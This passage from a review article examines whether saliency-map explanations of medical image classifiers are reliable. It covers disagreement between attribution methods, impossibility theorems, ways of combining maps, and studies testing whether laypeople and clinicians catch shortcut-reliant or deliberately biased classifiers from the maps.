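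Which network appears most stable depends on the measure as well as the method. ResNet50V2 is the most stable under both methods when measured by correlation, but it comes last on overlap. InceptionV3 has the highest overlap and the lowest correlation under LayerCAM, which could happen if its maps highlighted large areas. Two random areas that each cover 85 per cent of an image would have an overlap of about 0.74 on average. Elangovan and Ting do not report the size of the highlighted areas or results at other thresholds.

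It is also unclear whether a stable map is better here. InceptionV3 improved the most during fine-tuning, with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rising from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's barely changed. If a network changes a lot, a faithful map of it should perhaps change too. Elangovan and Ting nevertheless advise developers and hospitals to prefer DenseNet201 when explanations are critical. Testing two related methods at one threshold on one task is not enough to support that advice.

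### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave the problem its name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed. Elangovan and Ting attribute the second figure, 84 per cent, to a "large practitioner study", but it comes from these 25 interviews.

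The interviewees did not compare the raw numbers, because each method has its own scale. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods give these values to four regions of an X-ray:

| | Lesion | Tube | Heart | Rib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
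| Method B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The measures then give very different answers:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Regions in both top threes | 1.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of regions in the same order | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking | 0.80 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top-three regions with the same sign | 0.67 |
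| Rank agreement | Shared top-three regions with the same rank | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same region, rank and sign | 0.00 |

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On 1,449 photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored superpixels or individual pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

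LIME and KernelSHAP may agree so closely partly because they had few regions to rank, since the superpixels came from outlines of the photographed objects, which usually leave only a few. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad can highlight the same dog despite their near-zero correlation, because they can rank its pixels in unrelated orders. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, while Integrated Gradients measures how much each pixel contributes to that output.

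*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria in blood smears, maps where explanation methods agree and disagree. On one network, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agreed on the centre of the parasite and disagreed near its outer edge, which would hardly affect a diagnosis. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both agreement and disagreement were scattered in a salt-and-pepper pattern.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for a prediction about reoffending, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, a test that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

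Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. This suggests that machine learning specialists had no agreed procedure to pass on to radiologists, though it doesn't show how radiologists would choose.

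### Why no method fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general reason for disagreement. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network $f$ by a simple linear model $g$ around the image $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

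Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood, the set of altered images on which they should match. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients uses darkened copies, and LIME uses copies with some regions covered.

They prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. Here $d$ is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs.

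For example, suppose the score equals the brightness $x$ of one spot, capped at 1. The brightness can range from 0 to 2, and in this image it is 2.

| Linear approximation | Where it fits | Largest error from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0, from the plain gradient | Exactly, from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Slope 0.5, from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 | Exactly, at 0 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Best possible line, $0.25 + 0.5x$ | Roughly, everywhere | 0.25 |

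No straight line can do better than 0.25, because the score bends. The plain gradient correctly shows that slightly dimming the spot has no effect, and Integrated Gradients correctly shows that the spot accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the network. If the network is linear, $d$ is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere. But the proof relies on a neighbourhood chosen to include the input where the explanation does worst, and that input might look nothing like an X-ray. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that one method works best on all the images a hospital would produce.

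Han and colleagues also tested the methods on tables of health and credit data. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. The design of such a test therefore partly determines which methods do best. This may be one reason why the metrics in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues disagreed.

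Elangovan and Ting cite Han and colleagues' theorem as a formal basis for their own result, but it doesn't apply directly. The theorem's framework explicitly excludes Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and the theorem is about errors in explaining one network, not about which of several networks has more stable maps.

### When an attribution does no better than a coin toss

A stronger negative result appears in Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model behaves near the image, such as whether brightening a spot would raise the score. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

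- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score. It is also linear, so if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest.
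- The model could come from a rich class that allows any behaviour near the image and bends freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the rule's worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. A coin toss also achieves this, with 0.5 for both.

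The reason is easy to see with one feature. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score minus the baseline's score, whatever happens in between. Take a spot with a brightness of 0.5, a baseline of 0 where every model scores 0, and four models:

| Model | Score at 0.5 | Attribution | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.25, then falls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
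| Rises to 0.5 at 0.25, then stays flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falls to −0.5 at 0.25, then rises | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The spot has the same attribution in the first three models, but brightening it raises one score, lowers another and doesn't change the third. In the last model, the spot gets zero attribution, yet the score is sensitive to it. The plain gradient would distinguish all four. Completeness, which looked like an advantage of Integrated Gradients, is part of the problem because it ties the attribution to a distant baseline. The theorem also allows the baseline to be a set of images, so it covers Expected Gradients.

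This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on small networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting both whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, were also close to chance. These three sometimes did much better on tables of data.

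The image experiment tests single pixels, whereas people usually read a heat map by region, so it doesn't show that heat maps are useless for finding a chest tube. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar but more hopeful conclusion. It finds that common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. A hospital could try to establish separately whether its model has such properties.

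Disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout and finds that different types of model can make the same predictions but get different SHAP explanations of which features matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which may be one reason maps changed when Arun and colleagues retrained their networks.

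### Choosing a method by the question

One response is to decide first what the map is for. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation to a statistic such as an average, which is useful only if people know what question it answers. A radiologist who asks whether removing a chest tube from the image would change the diagnosis needs an occlusion test with a realistic fill, not a plain gradient.

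Han and colleagues propose a more mechanical rule, which is to choose a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were as simple as the explanation. For images, this rule favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, because both return the weights of a linear model. But those weights measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it, so the user still has to decide which of the two they want to know.

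A user with a precise enough question can skip the map and test the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark of 10 pixels, where the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5 per cent in those pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations of the network give a 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so at the same rate 20 pixels would need roughly 200 million.

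The other drawback is that a user must already suspect the watermark or the tube, and people often look at a saliency map because they don't know what might be wrong.

### Combining several methods

Another response is to merge the maps. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposed averaging them, and reported that the average was better at identifying important features and harder to manipulate than individual methods. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead choose the weights $\omega_i$ separately for each image, to minimise infidelity, sensitivity to noise, or the sum of the two:

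$$\phi^{\omega} = \sum_i \omega_i \phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

They prove that the combined map's squared error equals the weighted average of the individual maps' squared errors minus a term for how much the maps differ. Averaging helps most when the methods err in opposite directions. Suppose that covering a region lowers the score by 0.4. If two maps predict drops of 0.2 and 0.6, their average is correct. If they predict 0.6 and 0.8, their average of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than the mean of their separate errors (0.10) but higher than the better map's 0.04.

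The same pattern appears on ImageNet photographs. On a ResNet-18, the best single method had an infidelity of 2.92, a plain average of the methods' maps had 2.93, and an average with optimised weights had 2.60 (lower is better). The optimised maps also did better on metrics not used to choose the weights, including a deletion test.

However, the result depends on what the combination weights are chosen to optimise. Guided backpropagation was the most robust single method on three of the five networks in the robustness experiment, but its maps hardly changed in the weight-scrambling test on photographs. Optimising for robustness alone could therefore favour maps that depend little on what the network has learned. Decker and colleagues recommend optimising faithfulness as well, and acknowledge that combining methods would not remove a weakness they all share.

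A combined map is also harder to interpret. The best weights varied so much between images that a method's share often ranged from near 0% to near 100%. If one method highlights a lesion and another a chest tube because they measure different things, their average highlights both at half strength and no longer measures what either method did.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the network so that explanation methods agree more. This replaces the model that needed explaining with a different one, and the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

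### Naming one method and limiting the claim

The easiest response is to use one method and claim no more than it can support. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Under this approach, Elangovan and Ting would report that InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps, cut at 0.2, overlapped by 0.777 before and after fine-tuning. That is accurate, but a doctor who wants to know whether to trust the network would learn little from it.

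Disagreement between methods also leaves room for selective reporting. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, warn that whoever provides an explanation can choose the version that suits them. A manufacturer could try ten methods and truthfully report only the most reassuring result. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want manufacturers to name their method when they apply for approval of a medical device, and to repeat the validation if they later switch methods.

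## Can people catch a faulty classifier by looking at its saliency maps?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on one can score well in tests and then fail wherever the shortcut is missing. Even an imperfect saliency map might help people find shortcuts if it makes someone suspicious enough to investigate.

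Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was reading the questioners' facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

### Shortcuts that saliency maps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case of saliency maps exposing a faulty classifier. It compared two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs, a deep network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses well. The LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry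 a source tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older model's prediction but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". They needed this test because LRP can also highlight a conspicuous mark that has little to do with what the model learned, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

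The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, a semi-automated procedure that computes an LRP map for every image in a class and groups similar maps for a person to inspect. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the image. The network takes square inputs, so the software had padded the photographs, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

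In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt COVID-19 classifiers of a kind that several groups had reported as accurate. The training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

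Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, arrows, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. Inserting a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the odds, because the two sources of X-rays positioned patients differently.

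DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect the classifiers before they made the maps, because the classifiers had done badly on the Spanish images. But a test at another hospital can't catch every shortcut. They found that patient positioning differed in a similar way in the Spanish data, so a classifier could exploit it there too. Saliency maps can draw attention to a shortcut like this, which wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures.

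### Known and unknown shortcuts

These successes don't show how often maps fail to reveal a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. The tag, for instance, appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

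They then checked that each network had really learned the shortcut. If $j$ is the class with the shortcut and $x_+$ is image $x$ with the shortcut added, the spurious score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction for } x_+ \text{ is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \text{ is not } j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays that the network had assigned to other classes changes 90 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a shortcut and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts.

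The table shows SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. The researchers read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map highlights only the shortcut.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
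| Sound network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty network on blurred images, with the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when a faulty network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for a sound network. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Shared blank areas may account for some of this similarity, but a user who sees a highlighted tag can't be sure that the network relies on it.

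The methods did much worse on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A heat map cannot show blur. At best it would highlight the background, leaving the user to guess whether the scenery, colour or sharpness mattered.

To test whether saliency maps reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound networks on images without the shortcut. They concluded that none of the methods reliably reveals that a network is faulty, but their similarity scores support this less well than they claim. A high score would mean that the faulty network's maps look normal to the user, and only guided backpropagation scored high. The other methods' maps did differ, though perhaps no more than maps from two sound networks would, since retraining alone changed the maps in the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues.

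A faithful saliency map can't highlight a source tag in an image that has none. To catch a shortcut, the user has to look at an image that contains it and at the map for the class it predicts. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't suspect the source tag, but it was in the pictures they examined. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, "unknown" shortcuts were also absent from the images, which made the test harder. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations expose unknown shortcuts, and reaches more favorable conclusions about some explanations.

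Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These are the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
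|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty classifier lower than the sound one, with or without a warning. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Concept scores come from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user has defined with example images, such as stripes. TCAV can therefore test only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

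### What laypeople learn from maps of photographs

A more encouraging result comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, who ran experiments with 1,150 online participants. They reasoned that people understand a classifier if they can predict what it will do. Each person saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. Most groups also saw a saliency map with each training image, but nobody saw maps during the tests. The usefulness score is

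$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without maps}}$$

averaged over the three sessions, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped.

The experiments used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another separated two plant families by their leaves, a task non-experts find difficult. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. As a control, some participants saw maps of what catches the eye in an image, which contain no information about the classifier.

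| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those without maps. The type of explanation accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores on huskies and 4 per cent on leaves, but made no significant difference on foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on both huskies and leaves.

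The husky result shows that laypeople can learn to recognise a shortcut from saliency maps. It helped that the background was large and visible in the training pictures, and that half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants could see the maps highlight snow beside a husky labelled "wolf". A developer whose classifier is right 99 per cent of the time would see few such mistakes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. This explanation fits their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though with only three tasks, that relationship could have other causes. Showing only where the evidence is would also explain why maps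 are bad at revealing blur.

### Right and wrong predictions look equally convincing

People also use maps to decide whether to believe a single prediction. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* with 950 online participants in 19 studies, several of which used Grad-CAM. In the simpler task, people saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so participants couldn't check it against the picture.

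On photographs of birds, people believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. If half the predictions were wrong, people would correctly judge about 53 per cent of the bird predictions and 58 per cent of the ImageNet ones, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct. The maps helped mainly when the classifier was right, with participants choosing correctly 71.2 per cent of the time on birds and 51.2 per cent on ImageNet. When the classifier was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4 per cent of the time on birds and 30.0 per cent on ImageNet, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

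Grad-CAM may not be at fault here, because a network can base its prediction on the right part of a bird and still get the species wrong. A faithful map would then highlight the same place as a map of a correct prediction. The map is a problem if people take it as a reason to believe the prediction. Participants also valued the explanations far more than their results on these tasks justified. They said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

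### Do metric scores predict usefulness?

The metrics used to compare explanation methods were poor predictors of how well these participants did. Colin and colleagues compared their usefulness scores with deletion scores and found a weak, if anything negative, relationship. Some methods that scored best on deletion were among the least useful. Kim and colleagues compared people's confidence in a prediction with three localization metrics, including the pointing game and IoU, and found almost no correlation.

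Faithfulness may still matter despite both results. Deletion scores may measure it poorly, since faithfulness metrics often disagree. A faithful map can also be too intricate for people to use. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by compressed file size, much as Su and colleagues had done with radar images. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

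Which method helps people most also depends on the task. The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves. Grad-CAM's smooth patches are enough to show that a classifier uses the background, but finding the veins or edge of a leaf requires finer detail. Chaszczewicz argues that even a perfect metric would not be enough, because users judge a map by looking at it, and someone has to check that their conclusions help with their task.

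### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Online participants have no expertise in leaves or foxes, but doctors can compare a map with what they know about disease, which ought to help them notice when a model is using the wrong part of an image. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

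The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They read two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations with the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

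| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The problem was therefore visible in the maps, but the clinicians either didn't notice which features were highlighted or didn't realise that this should count against the prediction.

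The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit from explanations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect on accuracy in the biased cases ran from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, which would recover more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, whereas Colin and colleagues' participants saw 15 examples before their last test, half of them wrong, and so had a better chance to recognise a pattern.

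### When a good explanation makes bad advice persuasive

In a related experiment published in 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. The table shows how often the physicians reached the right diagnosis.

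| AI advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw boxes made significantly better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, most physicians missed the right diagnosis with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether or not it was correct. They did not rate it as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the boxes influenced them. Paul Yi, one of the radiologists who led the work, warned in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America against relying too much on the computer, because AI is sometimes wrong.

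On these figures, boxes would still be the better choice for most tools. They raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by at most 2.5 when it was wrong, so they would improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But the gain comes from making advice easier to accept, not from helping physicians reject mistakes.

Three radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a high-performing system, so the boxes were neater and more plausible than most heat maps from real networks. The study also had no group without explanations. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* did include unannotated X-rays, and found that annotations helped physicians who were not radiologists. All the advice in that second study was correct, so it didn't test whether annotations help anyone resist bad advice.

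### Does usefulness carry over from laypeople to clinicians?

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the study that most clearly compares an AI prediction with and without a saliency map. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Adding the map did not improve accuracy significantly. SmoothGrad had been one of the more useful methods for laypeople in two of the three tasks that Colin and colleagues set.

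The tasks differ too much for this to show that experts benefit less than laypeople. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's output, whereas the neurosurgeons had to diagnose the patient. The neurosurgeons may also have needed no help to find the abnormality. The results of Kim and colleagues match the clinical studies more closely. In both, people judged individual predictions, and the explanations did little to help them recognise the wrong ones.

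Explanations help some clinicians find errors. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one of three types of explanation let clinicians check individual lesions and notice local mistakes, but it did not help them judge how the system had used those lesions to assign a stage. They most trusted a type that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to read.

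Many clinical studies measure trust instead of performance, but trust can rise without performance improving. Of seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust correlated only weakly (0.087) with the overlap between the AI's reasons and their own, even though the analysis covered only images on which they agreed with the AI's diagnosis.

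The evidence is also limited. The review of clinical impact rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 118 people compared LIME and LRP with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, perhaps because they show which features matter as well as where they are. But the participants were not medical experts, so this advantage may not hold for doctors.

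### A tool for developers or for the bedside?

The case for saliency maps is strongest while developers are still checking a model. DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using a model on patients. Their own audit supports this because they could compare many images, edit the suspicious features, measure the effect and then change the training data, none of which a doctor with one patient can do.

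The chance of seeing a shortcut depends heavily on how many images a person checks. The source tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so a person has a 20 per cent chance of seeing a tag in one random horse picture and a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one in 20. If a shortcut appears in only 1 per cent of images, checking 20 gives an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, and checking 500 gives a 99 per cent chance. Few people would study 500 heat maps carefully, which is a good reason to group them automatically, as SpRAy does.

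Developers also need tests that don't depend on maps, because some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of mammography models that learned the look of images from one manufacturer's machines. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such problems in the data by training "detective" networks that respond only to a particular property, then checking whether they can separate COVID-19 X-rays from others. The networks for sharpness and contrast could separate them on COVIDx, a widely available collection. The tests found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had compiled.

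In clinical use, the usual argument is that doctors can treat a strange map as a warning not to trust the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls it an "immediate red flag" when a model reaches the right answer from the wrong part of an image, and recommends that radiologists review explanations routinely and report odd ones to developers. The same review warns that a plausible but unfaithful map looks exactly like a faithful one, so a normal-looking map is little proof that the model is sound.

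Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, question whether explainability is worth pursuing in clinical care. The experiments on clinicians justify a narrower objection, that explanations have not been shown to protect patients from a faulty model, which is the reason regulators have given for wanting them. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, similarly write that an explanation may persuade people while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable. The experiments don't show that explanations make diagnoses worse on average, however, and marks on an X-ray can help a non-specialist find a lesion.

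A hospital that wants to use saliency maps as a safeguard should test whether they help its radiologists catch faulty predictions. It could show the radiologists a mixture of sound and deliberately faulty predictions, with and without maps, and count how many faulty ones they reject. It should also count the sound predictions they reject, because a map can make a sound prediction look faulty by highlighting a hospital tag that the model doesn't rely on.
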